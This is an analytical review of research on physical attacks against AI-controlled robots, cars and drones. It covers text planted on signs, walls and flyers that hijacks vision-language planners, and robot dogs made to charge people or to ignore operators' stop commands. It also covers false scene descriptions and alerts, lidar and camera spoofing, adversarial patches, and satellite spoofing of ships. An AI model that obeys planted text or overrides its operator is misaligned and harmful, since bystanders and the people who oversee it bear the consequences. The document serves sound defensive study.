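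They also attribute Qwen's resistance to inattention, and write that it obeyed whenever it mentioned a note. Their own counts contradict this. Qwen mentioned a note and rejected it in about 345 trials (20.2% of the roughly 1,710 in which it resisted the attack), and mentioned a note and obeyed it in only 90. It therefore rejected roughly four in five of the notes it mentioned, whereas by the same calculation GPT-4o rejected about a quarter and Gemini just over two-fifths. Qwen mentioned notes less often than the other two, but it also seems to have been better at rejecting them.

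Adding an instruction to ignore any text in the scene cut the attacks' success rate to 6.7% with GPT-4o and 0.3% with Gemini. Blanking out all text in the photographs stopped every attack. Neither defense suits a robot that must read medicine labels or shelf numbers.

### Household robots and navigation

A robot that has no other task can also take instructions from text on a wall. In *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) placed harmful instructions on surfaces in simulated rooms and gave the household agent no instruction from a user, to test whether the model's safety training would stop it from planning the harmful act. The training failed to stop Qwen3-VL 75% of the time and GPT-4o 59% of the time. Two existing defences still let through 52% and 65% of attacks. In a second set of tests, the planted text was meant to stop agents from carrying out legitimate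 tasks, and the share of tasks they planned successfully dropped by 77% with Qwen3-VL and 57% with GPT-4o.

Injected text is less effective at getting a robot to carry out a long chain of actions. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the text of a notice directly into what a simulated kitchen robot observed. They tested one goal of two separate actions (breaking a mug and an egg) and another of four actions that depended on each other. Across the three kinds of wording they tried on both goals, the robot completed an average of 63% of the actions in the short goal and 15% of those in the long one. The same text worked better in the task description, because the planning module then broke the attacker's goal into steps. A notice reached only the module that chose the next action, so the robot kept returning to its legitimate plan.

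Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assumed an attacker who knew much less than the one in Burbano and colleagues' work. This attacker knew the system's name but not what the user had asked for. On a real ground vehicle, printed text succeeded 80% to 98% of the time across six models. But they counted an attack as successful whenever a target word appeared in the model's output, so a model that quoted the sign while declining to follow it would count as hijacked. This matters less for navigation, where the model mostly outputs the name of an action, than for their question-answering and planning tests.

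The words also have to be legible. In tests by Ling and colleagues, attacks succeeded 81% to 99% of the time when the text was one metre from the vehicle, but only 5% to 36% of the time at five metres. Distance therefore gives some protection to a robot that passes a sign from afar, but very little to one that drives towards it.

*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) compared five language models on a simulated wheeled robot that reads text on objects and then decides where to drive. Two of them, with about 4 billion and 70 billion parameters, obeyed all three planted texts in every run. Two mid-sized models always resisted the bluntest text and always obeyed the other two. Size didn't predict resistance in this group, but with only one model per size, the test can't show what did. Dorzhiev ran each text 100 times per model, but with settings that make a model give nearly the same answer each time. The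 results are therefore solid for those three texts but weak evidence of how the models would respond to others.

| Study | Machine and setting | Where the words were | Attack success rate | Real hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burbano and colleagues | Drone landing, driving, tracking | Signs in the scene | 73% to 92% with GPT-4o | Small vehicle, 88% and 93% with GPT-4o |
| Li, Kang and colleagues | Household agents | Walls and other surfaces | 75% with Qwen3-VL, 59% with GPT-4o | None |
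| Samarakoon and colleagues | Sorting arm | Printed note on the table | 5% to 29% by model | Photographs of a real workspace, no movement |
| Ling and colleagues | Navigation, planning, questions | Everyday objects and posters | Above 70% in most simulated tests | Ground vehicle, 80% to 98% |
| Nagaraja and colleagues | Kitchen robots | Notice text inserted into observations | 20% to 70% of a two-action goal | None |
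| Dorzhiev | Wheeled robot | Text on objects | 0% to 100% by model and text | None |

These rates are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks or the machines, because each team defined success differently and several wrote or selected texts to suit the models they tested. Four of the six teams tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Both teams that used real vehicles found high rates, so the effect is unlikely to depend on clean simulated images.

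### Demonstrations on robot dogs

Newer planning models have also followed planted words, at least in a conference demonstration. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, describes the demonstration at the security conference Black Hat USA. A team called BT6 used a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with Google's planning models Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. Google had released version 2.0 to developers less than a month before.

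The team attacked only through the robot's standard camera and microphone. Speech near the robot made it behave more aggressively, and a printed code made it run at a person. BT6 divides such failures into three kinds. The robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety rules, it may take commands from the attacker instead of the operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later commands. The last kind is especially worrying because the operator may be telling the robot to stop.

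Antipov gives no number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but not how reliable it is. He also reports BT6's finding that the Go2's firmware contains a skill for attacking people and a command that switches off obstacle avoidance. Planted words can only trigger what a machine is able to do, so an attack is more dangerous if the manufacturer lets the planner use functions like these.

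iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026), a news report from Taiwan, describes a simpler demonstration by VicOne, a company that specialises in vehicle and robot security. VicOne had trained a robot dog to take up a fighting stance when it saw a picture of a boxer and to make a heart sign when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher placed a flyer containing words about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog raised its fists. The dog had no task beyond matching pictures to gestures, so there was no order for the flyer to override. The words changed what the model took the picture to show, which is closer to misperception than to a hijacked task.

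### False descriptions that contain no command

Many planners work from a text description of the scene instead of images. Other software produces this description from the camera's view, stating what objects are present, where they are and whether the last action worked. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when part of the description is false. Without altering the user's instruction or adding a command, they changed the description so that, for instance, an agent asked to pick up bread picked up a tomato.

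With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the false descriptions produced the attacker's plan in 99% of cases on average across three simulators, and the agent achieved the attacker's result in 46%. GPT-5.6-luna produced the attacker's plan less often, in 79% of cases, but its rate of completed attacks was almost the same. The rest failed for ordinary reasons, such as an object out of reach or a missing step in the plan. These rates cover only the tasks that an agent could complete without interference, which ranged from 25% to 70% of the total, depending on the model and simulator.

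In a household simulator called AI2-THOR, Liu, Wang and colleagues compared the false description with an explicit command put in the same place. The command produced the attacker's plan 6.7% of the time with GPT-5.6-luna and 5.8% with Qwen-3.6-Plus, while the false description did so 48% and 100% of the time, respectively. Both models were fairly good at refusing planted commands in that setting, but this gave them little or no protection against false descriptions. In the other two simulators, commands worked 29% to 81% of the time with the same models, though always less often than false descriptions. The models' resistance to planted commands therefore depends partly on the system around them.

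The study starts with the false text already inside the system. Liu, Wang and colleagues mention manipulated perception and corrupted maps as possible causes but don't demonstrate either, and they say their rates measure what follows a false description, not how likely one is. CHAI's rooftop sign shows one way false text can get in, because it gave a planner a false claim about safety through its camera alone. A corrupted sensor signal could be another.

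The experimenters also ran one demonstration on a humanoid robot, which they instructed to walk a fixed route and return. When given a false description of its surroundings, the robot left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The experimenters wrote the descriptions by hand for both the normal and the attacked run, because this robot didn't send images to its planner. The demonstration therefore shows that false text can change a real robot's path, but not that an outsider could have put the text there.

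### False warnings that stop a cautious robot

False information can also exploit a robot's caution. In a *semantic denial-of-service* attack, an attacker stops a robot by inserting a few words that sound like a safety alert into its audio input. The robot is following its rules, because it should stop for a real alert. The failure is one of fact integrity, since the robot treats a false alert as true.

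Researchers who tried such alerts on four vision-language models found that phrases of one to five tokens could halt or disrupt a robot's task. A series of different phrases worked better than one phrase repeated, apparently because the models treated the phrases as corroborating each other, even though all came through the same unverified audio channel.

The team then tested seven defences that change the model's written instructions. They found a trade-off, because instructions that made a robot better at ignoring false alerts also affected how it responded to real hazards. On some models the strongest defences reduced the number of complete stops, but the robot was still disrupted because it kept acknowledging the alert instead of working, or passed on false alarms of its own. An evaluator who counts only complete stops may therefore rate a defence highly even though the attacker still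 achieves most of what they wanted.

Better instructions seem unlikely to remove this trade-off, because a bystander's real warning and an attacker's imitation can consist of the same words. A transcript doesn't show who is speaking or whether the hazard exists. The researchers therefore blame the design of systems that pass unverified speech straight to the model that chooses the robot's actions.

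Other experiments found the same weakness using different methods. Nagaraja and colleagues planted a false report that the fridge was faulty and offered an alternative place to put the food. In nine of ten runs, the robot completed neither its own task nor the attacker's goal. Dorzhiev fed a simulated robot false distance readings that showed a clear path ahead and obstacles in every other direction. The robot stopped in all 30 runs, although it could have driven forward.

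Dorzhiev's attack required access to the robot's internal messages, and he acknowledges that an attacker with that access could have commanded the motors directly. He studied the indirect route because it leaves less evidence, since a log would show a robot responding sensibly to obstacles.

A robot that stops is usually safer than one that moves its arm as an attacker instructs, but stopping isn't always safe. A vehicle can stop in front of traffic, and a drone that abandons its task still has to land somewhere. Even when stopping harms nobody, a delivery robot is not much use to its owner if any passer-by can halt it with two words.

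### From one robot to the next

Planted text can also make one robot act on what another has read. Nagaraja and colleagues tested this with simulated kitchen robots that share one GPT-4o-mini planner. In each round, the model receives every robot's observations in one prompt and returns an action for each robot. The researchers added a false notice to only one robot's observations. The notice called for the mug and the egg to be broken.

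With two robots, a notice seen by the first led the second to join the attack in all five runs, but a notice seen by the second never affected the first. With three robots, text planted with the first robot spread to each of the other two in three of five runs, while text planted with the last robot spread to neither of the others.

Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this to the order of the prompt, saying that the model has already chosen the first robot's action by the time it reaches the second robot's notice. But the model reads the whole prompt before it writes any action, so this can't be the full explanation. They also found that when both robots saw the notice, the second still did about three times as much of the attacker's work as the first. This suggests that the model may give unexpected jobs to robots later in the list, whichever robot saw the notice. The researchers' advice to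 put the robots that handle untrusted input last fits the results, but it relies on a pattern whose cause is uncertain.

An attack is also harder to investigate when robots hand work to each other. When the first robot saw the notice, it mostly kept putting food away while the second did more of the breaking. In three of five runs the team also finished its chores, so a supervisor who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have noticed nothing wrong. Someone who examined the robot that broke the mug would have found nothing suspicious in its observations.

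When each robot had its own call to the model, with only its own observations, the notice's effect spread to the second robot in none of five runs, compared with three of five when the robots shared a call. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the spread rate extends to 43%. Samples this small also give noisy results, and the same shared setup had produced spread in all five runs of an earlier batch. The robot that saw the notice still followed it when the calls were separate.

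The robots still shared a memory, which left another route for an attack. Nagaraja and colleagues wrote twelve more texts to get past the separation. They tried eleven of them once each, and none made the second robot carry out the attack. The twelfth, which they tried five times, presented the attacker's action as a way to protect the food the robots were already handling. The false claim entered the shared memory every time, and in four runs the second robot began to explain its ordinary work as protection against the invented hazard. It acted on the claim once, breaking the egg after it had put the food away and had nothing left to do.

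## How well does deceiving cameras, lidar and microphones work outside the laboratory?

Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from the lidar of a car driving at 60 km/h, and printed patches have made real robot arms fail most of their tasks. Published attacks on road signs have been much less effective against production cars. In a test of four car models, only two of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car worked.

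Deceiving cameras, lidar and microphones is the most studied part of the subject. Liu and colleagues collected 58 attack records, 29 of which involve perception and sensors, but they caution that the number of papers measures research interest, not danger.

An attacker can make a machine perceive something false in two ways. The first, *sensor spoofing*, feeds a sensor a false signal so that its raw reading is wrong. The second alters an object, such as a road sign, so that the sensor records it accurately but the recognition software misidentifies it. Neither method needs words that the machine can read.

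### How a false signal gets in

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections. If a pulse returns after time $t$, and $c$ is the speed of light, the distance to the surface is

$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

A lidar sends laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections to build a cloud of points that shows the shapes around it. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that a laser pulse from another source reaches the receiver through the same physical channel as a real reflection, so the sensor registers it as one. False pulses can add points that look like an obstacle, or drown out the true reflections so that a real obstacle disappears.

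*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to disrupt a camera at several stages. Strong light can saturate the image chip, and a projector can add a picture to the scene. Laser light can leave coloured stripes, because many cameras record an image line by line. Electromagnetic interference can corrupt the image on its way from the chip to the processor. Sound can shake the motion sensor used to steady the picture, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the image.

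Microphones respond to ultrasound and laser light as well as audible sound, so an attacker can send a speech recogniser noise or a voice command that people in the room may not hear. A false command breaks instruction integrity, unlike a false image or lidar point, which normally breaks fact integrity.

### From a false detection to the brakes

A false sensor reading causes harm only if it changes what the machine does. Self-driving software typically detects objects in each frame, tracks them from frame to frame, predicts where they will go and then plans the vehicle's movements. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks against vehicles, traces errors through these stages.

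Tracking objects across frames can both hinder and help an attacker. Tracking software can filter out a ghost (a false object) that appears for only one frame, but once it starts tracking a ghost, it continues through short gaps. Prediction software can then extend the ghost's path into the car's lane, which makes the car brake hard. The attacker therefore doesn't need to place false points close to the car, where ghosts are hardest to fake. Hiding a real obstacle is harder than creating a ghost because the tracker tolerates occasional missed detections, so the attack must succeed in nearly every frame.

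Errors in a vehicle's estimate of its position affect its steering. Many vehicles make this estimate by matching lidar points to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes a real-world attack that caused a lidar-equipped robot to miscalculate its position as it travelled.

Ordinary engineering details can stop an attack that works on a simplified system. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car made the software predict that the car would move. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, would make no prediction for a stationary car.

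### Road signs and production cars

Early demonstrations showed that false signs could fool real vehicles. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. A survey, *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), describes an experiment in which a vehicle treated projected traffic signs as real. Neither result shows how many other cars would make the same mistake.

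Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from recognition software, and tested them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented the results at the security conference NDSS in 2025. They prepared each attack on two publicly available sign-recognition models, because an attacker would not normally have the car's own software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign.

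Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs, both in stop sign tests on the same car. The other 28 failed every time. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when an attack prepared on one model was tried on another. The published rates also did not reliably predict which attacks would work on the cars. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while one of the two that worked had a published rate of 18.9%.

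Wang and colleagues think that the cars' memory explains much of this. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To fake a sign, it has to succeed only once. If a car has $m$ such moments, and the attack succeeds at each with probability $x$, the chances are

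$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the attacker hides a real sign 3% of the time and fakes one 97% of the time. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to their own measurements, one hiding attack's success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, even though the attacker knew the recognition model.

Memory can't be the whole explanation. The car that forgot signs resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, and the car that was fooled was one that remembered them. The formula also treats each moment as independent. If stickers that fool a car at 20 metres also tend to fool it at 15, hiding a sign is easier than the formula predicts and faking one is harder. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars, so their finding that fake signs are the greater danger rests on calculation and on tests of research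 models.

The cars also drove at only 5 mph, which gave them far longer than usual to recognise each sign. Suppose that a car can read a sign from 30 metres, needs one second to memorise it, and faces an attack that works 80% of the time at each moment. The formula then gives the attack about a 5% chance of hiding the sign from a car doing 5 mph, and about a 61% chance at 30 mph. The low attack success rate in the test may therefore make the cars look safer than they would be on the road.

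Each combination also had only three runs, and zero successes in three runs is compatible with a true success rate as high as 71%. The failures are more convincing taken together, since the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 runs. They suggest that most of these attacks don't transfer to most cars, but not that any particular car is immune. Because success meant that the car failed to display the sign, the test doesn't show what a driver or an automatic braking system would have done.

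### Lidar at driving speed

Until recently, no demonstrated lidar attack had worked beyond 15 metres or on a vehicle approaching faster than 5 km/h. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports that an early team could create false points only farther from the lidar than its own spoofing device, and that a later team placed them closer than the device.

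In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended lidar spoofing to 110 metres and 60 km/h. A roadside device tracked an approaching car on a private road and tried to hide a pedestrian from its lidar. The team measured success from 70 metres away, once the car had reached full speed. They tested two lidars. One has *pulse fingerprinting*, which helps it recognise its own pulses. The other could be defeated by the simpler of the team's two attacks.

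The table compares the results at 60 km/h with how often the software missed the pedestrian when there was no attack. Each baseline miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate that Sato and colleagues report.

| Distance to pedestrian | Simpler attack: missed without it | Simpler attack: success rate | Fingerprinted lidar: missed without attack | Fingerprinted lidar: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
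| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The result for the first lidar is strong because a car travelling at 60 km/h that first detects a pedestrian at 20 metres will probably not stop in time. The car needs about 20 metres to stop once it starts braking, and a one-second delay before braking adds nearly 17 more.

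With the fingerprinted lidar, the attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres, but at 20 to 30 metres the software missed the pedestrian no more often under attack than without it. The paper's headline success rate of at least 96% up to the braking distance applies only to the first lidar. Sato and colleagues attribute the lower success rate with the fingerprinted lidar to their own equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal, and expect that better engineering could correct this.

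A person drove the car in these high-speed tests, and the pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane, so the team measured whether the system detected the pedestrian, not whether the car braked. In separate tests, they attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, another open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. In another run, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that existed only in its lidar data and stayed there throughout the attack.

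These results show that a false lidar signal can cause a collision, but Sato and colleagues didn't test a commercial robotaxi, and they acknowledge that operators may have private countermeasures. The device was expensive, and the team designed it for flat, straight roads. Some newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats the method that created the false wall.

### Robot arms

Robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models have proved easier to disrupt. Lu and colleagues tested four such models with six camera attacks and two microphone attacks, first in a simulator and then on a real robot arm that picked up and placed blocks. The models completed 33 of 40 trials on the real arm without an attack, but only 12 of 240 under the camera attacks. During the attacks, the arm dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically.

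Lu and colleagues say that the real results strongly match the simulated ones, but some models did much worse on the real arm. Under the strongest simulated light projection, the model π0 completed between 77% and 98% of its tasks, depending on the type of task. On the real arm, it completed one of ten. A manufacturer that tested π0 only in the simulator would have greatly underestimated the effect of projected light.

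The results of the microphone attacks varied more by model. When a false voice command contradicted the user's request, π0 still completed nine of ten real trials, but OpenVLA-OFT, which is built to follow language more closely, completed none. When noise drowned out the user's instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed seven of ten, apparently because it could infer the task from the objects on the table.

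Printed patterns also work against real robot arms and need no special signal. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a patch in the camera's view cut an arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that most of the effect of a specially designed object carried over from simulation to a real two-armed robot.

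Some of this damage depends little on the attacker's skill. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, an open model that many of these teams use, failed 23% of its tasks in simulation with nothing added to the scene, 50% with a random patch and 100% with a patch designed to mislead it. Comparing only the first and last figures would overstate the effect of the patch's design, because a random patch also causes failures. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, failed 3% of tasks with no patch and 20% with a random one.

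A patch can also control where a robot moves, not just make it fail. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a printed patch made a real robot arm move to a position the researchers had chosen and stay there until they removed the patch. The arm then resumed its task.

Training on disturbed images helps, at least against disturbances that the model has already seen. After Lu and colleagues retrained their models on a mixture of clean and attacked images, OpenVLA's success rate under moderate simulated blur rose from almost zero to between 8% and 67%, depending on the type of task. But the training images included the same six kinds of attack as the test, so the result doesn't show how the models would handle a new one. Guo, Wu and colleagues, in *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, found that models hardened against visual disturbance were no more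 robust to disturbed instructions or actions. Hardening can also create a new weakness. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), who attacked models with a spotlight in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, link robustness to changes in lighting with blindness to colour.

### How one wrong movement leads to the next

Because each movement changes the robot's next view, a small visual error can grow. Suppose that a false image pushes an arm 1 mm off course at every step. If $e_t$ is the total error after $t$ steps, and $g$ describes how the model reacts to being off course, then

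$$e_{t+1} = (1+g)\,e_t + 1$$

If the model corrects a tenth of its error at each step ($g = -0.1$), the error never exceeds 10 mm. If the unfamiliar view increases the error by a tenth at each step ($g = 0.1$), the arm is 164 mm off course after 30 steps. The false signal is the same in both cases, so a test on single images can't show which will happen.

Attacks disrupt long tasks more than short ones. Under moderate simulated laser light, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 85% to 68% on one set of short tasks and from 54% to 16% on long ones. Growing errors could explain this, but a long task also gives the robot more separate chances to fail, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Errors don't always grow beyond recovery, since the arm resumed its work once the patch was gone.

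### Do several sensors protect one another?

The usual objection to these attacks is that real vehicles have several kinds of sensor. Combining their readings, which is called *sensor fusion*, does make an attack on a single sensor harder. If false pulses hide a car from the lidar, the camera may still see it. Zhang, Luo and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or positioning, and researchers had tested only four of them against a system that used fusion. Success rates for the other 55 are therefore weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on vehicles that combine sensors, and the protection that fusion gives is also poorly measured.

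Sensor fusion can fail when the sensors share a weakness. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe a physical object designed to escape detection by both camera and lidar. They also describe an attack on lidar alone, which worked because the fusion software gave the lidar data more weight. Fusion also depends on timing. When Zhang, Luo and colleagues delayed the lidar data by one second in recorded driving, the combined system missed a vehicle ten metres ahead. Two sensors that rely on the car's estimated position can both fail if that estimate is wrong, for instance because of a forged satellite signal. Li and colleagues, whose survey covers more than 500 papers, list the fragility of fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

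Sometimes no second sensor is available to check the first. A lidar can confirm that a sign exists but generally can't read the number on it. A map could supply the number, but for 12 of the 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found only cameras mentioned in the manufacturers' websites and manuals. Adding more lidars may not help either. Sato and colleagues note that lidars interfere with one another where their views overlap, so probably only one covers each area.

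The software also needs a rule for what to do when two sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one real obstacle in 100 and report one false obstacle every 1,000 km, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses one real obstacle in 10,000 but brakes unnecessarily twice as often as with one sensor. If it brakes only when both report one, false alarms almost disappear, but it misses about two real obstacles in 100.

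If a car with two sensors brakes when either one reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by adding a fake obstacle to the lidar data. If it brakes only when both report one, an attacker can make it hit a real obstacle by hiding that obstacle from the lidar. A third independent sensor and a majority vote would protect against both attacks, provided that the attacker can deceive only one sensor at a time. Real fusion software combines sensor data in subtler ways, but its designers still have to trade missed obstacles against false alarms.

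Neither Zhang, Luo and colleagues nor Sato and colleagues measured how many false alarms fusion adds. The number matters because a car would compare its sensors constantly but rarely be attacked. A car that compares its sensors ten times a second, and wrongly finds a conflict once in 100,000 comparisons, will raise a false alarm about every three hours of driving. A manufacturer might respond by making the check less sensitive. Wang and colleagues speculate that pressure to reduce false alarms may be one reason the car they fooled was so vulnerable.

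Other checks compare the car's sensor data with data from outside the car. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, compare lidar scans from neighbouring vehicles, assuming that an attacker can usually deceive only one vehicle at a time. The method works only if neighbouring vehicles can see the same place and their messages are genuine.

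*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, adding a phantom second arm to the camera image cut OpenVLA's success rate to between 1% and 7%. As a defence, it proposes comparing the camera image with readings from the robot arm's joint sensors. This can expose a false image of the arm, but not a fake object such as a cup, because the joint sensors only measure the arm's own position.

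## What has false satellite positioning done to ships, aircraft and vehicles?

False satellite signals have made more than a thousand ships report being in places they never visited, and they probably led an airliner off its approach path in December 2025. They may also have helped put a large container ship aground, although that conclusion comes from tracking companies and researchers, not accident investigators. The best-known evidence on self-driving cars is a 2020 study that used recorded drives and a simulator.

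All of these are failures of fact integrity, since a satellite signal contains no orders.

### How a receiver works out where it is

Navigation satellites broadcast the time and their own positions. GPS is the American system, Galileo is the European one, and GNSS is the general term. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive and multiplies by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so the distance it calculates to satellite $i$ is

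$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the clock error. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so a tiny change in timing moves the answer a long way.

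The format of civilian signals is public so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, and most of these signals include no proof of who sent them. A transmitter that imitates them with different timing changes the measured distances $\rho_i$, so the receiver calculates the wrong position even though it solves its equations correctly. The false signal doesn't need much power, because real signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes an industry working group's finding that a false signal overpowers the real ones "quite easily".

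Satellite *spoofing* makes a receiver report a false position. *Jamming* drowns the signals in noise, so the receiver has no position at all. A crew can usually see that a position is missing, but a false one may look normal. People often confuse the two terms, so early reports of an incident can mislead. For example, in Ship Management International's *Pole Star Global comments on MSC vessel grounding after reported GPS jamming*, an executive of the tracking company Pole Star Global attributes a false ship position to "GPS jamming", then describes fake signals.

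### False positions that spread to others

Ships and aircraft also broadcast their positions. The International Maritime Organization requires the Automatic Identification System (AIS) on all passenger ships and on other vessels above 300 gross tons. AIS sends out the ship's identity, course, speed and GPS position. Aircraft have a similar system called ADS-B. Both systems are designed to let anyone nearby read the messages, and neither gives receivers a way to check who sent them.

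An AIS message can therefore be false because the ship's transponder repeats a false position from its GPS receiver, or because someone transmits a false message while the receiver works correctly. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) reports between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that had probably falsified their own positions. One was the tanker *Hyperion*, which appeared to be on land near Vladivostok while other ships on the same route reported normal positions. Switching AIS off would have been simpler than falsifying a position, but insurers and ports treat a missing signal as a warning sign.

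Digital signatures would make it harder for a stranger to impersonate a ship. They wouldn't stop an owner from lying about his own ship, or a transponder from signing a false position supplied by its satellite receiver.

A false position also affects aircraft collision warnings. The Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Mitigation of Consequences of Failures in GPS / GNSS* (2026) lists false ADS-B positions among the ways interference could lead to a mid-air collision.

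### How much interference there is

Airlines and shipping companies now deal with interference every day. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted an average of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025, according to *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* by FlightSafety, a pilot-training company. BB.LV's *Aircraft Leap of a Thousand Miles* (2026), which relays data given to the BBC, describes a rapid rise in Europe, especially around the Baltic. At sea, interference affects hundreds of vessels a day, according to *GNSS Interference in Maritime*, the RNT Foundation's summary of a report by the UK's Royal Institute of Navigation. UKMTO, a British centre that collects reports from merchant ships, received significantly more interference reports between October 3 and 7, 2025 than in the same part of the previous week (UKMTO, 2025).

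These figures can't be added or compared, because one spoofing transmitter can produce dozens of reports, and crews that don't notice the spoofing don't report it. Raymaker and colleagues avoided that problem by directly searching the AIS records of more than 367,000 vessels over about ten weeks, from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They looked for impossible movement, such as a speed above 60 knots or a position more than 5 km from where the ship's previous motion would have put it. They then looked for places where many ships showed such movement together, which a broken transponder on one ship can't explain.

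They found 31 such zones and judged the evidence for spoofing to be strong in 22. Outside reports support 13 of those, and the only evidence for the other nine is the pattern of movement. Across the whole dataset, 2,663 vessels (about 0.7%) had at least one sustained episode, typically lasting 40 minutes. That number includes some ships that had faulty transponders or falsified their own positions. Estimates for individual zones are much less certain. In the Gulf of Mexico, 13 vessels were affected under the strict definition and 1,196 under the loose one.

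The method also misses any false position less than 5 km from the true one. Crews are least likely to notice these smaller errors, which can still be large enough to put a ship on a reef. The study is therefore better evidence of how widespread spoofing is than of how much danger it causes. The maritime analytics company Windward reported that false jumps grew from an average of 600 km in late 2024 to 6,300 km in early 2025, according to gCaptain, a shipping news site. Larger jumps are not necessarily more dangerous, because crews can recognize them more easily.

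Many of the affected ships were probably not targets. Near Gaza, dozens of vessels appeared to jump to the same airport in Jordan, at times that matched escalations in the fighting. Raymaker and colleagues hypothesise that air defences were trying to mislead drones and that the ships were within range. They can't confirm this because AIS data doesn't show who was transmitting the false signals.

### The *MSC Antonia* and other ships

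The *MSC Antonia*, a 75,000-ton container ship, ran aground in the Red Sea on May 10, 2025, and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. Its AIS track had jumped onto a straight line that the ship didn't follow. Other vessels had reported several hours of interference in the Red Sea the day before the grounding.

Raymaker and colleagues found the same false line in data from January. On January 21, the bulk carrier *Charmous* and at least 11 nearby ships jumped in the same way, and their false tracks match the latitude of the *Antonia*'s to the fifth decimal place, or about one metre. (The paper puts this five months before the grounding, but the gap is less than four.) This close match is strong evidence that the *Antonia*'s receiver was calculating a false position and that the source had been active for months.

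The AIS record is weaker evidence that the false position caused the grounding. Several independent analysts think it did, but MSC had not publicly confirmed this when the trade magazine Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The article explains that officers who rely on an electronic chart can misjudge their position without seeing any error. This is plausible, but an AIS record shows only what the receiver calculated, not whether an officer or an autopilot steered by that position or whether anyone checked it against the radar. Spoofing was also common enough in the area that a ship could have a false position and run aground for another reason.

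Three weeks later, on May 31, 2025, the bulk carrier *Meshka* hit a shoal in the Sound, the strait between Sweden and Denmark. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's final report, *MESHKA* (2026), attributes the grounding to inadequate voyage planning and does not list satellite interference among the causes. The ship's electronic chart system had no detailed charts of the Sound, and the planned route ran straight across the shoal. A seaman was steering by hand on the master's orders, and someone on the bridge acknowledged a depth alarm without acting on it. Raymaker and colleagues had found one of their zones near Copenhagen, on the same strait, so anyone guessing from location might have wrongly suspected spoofing.

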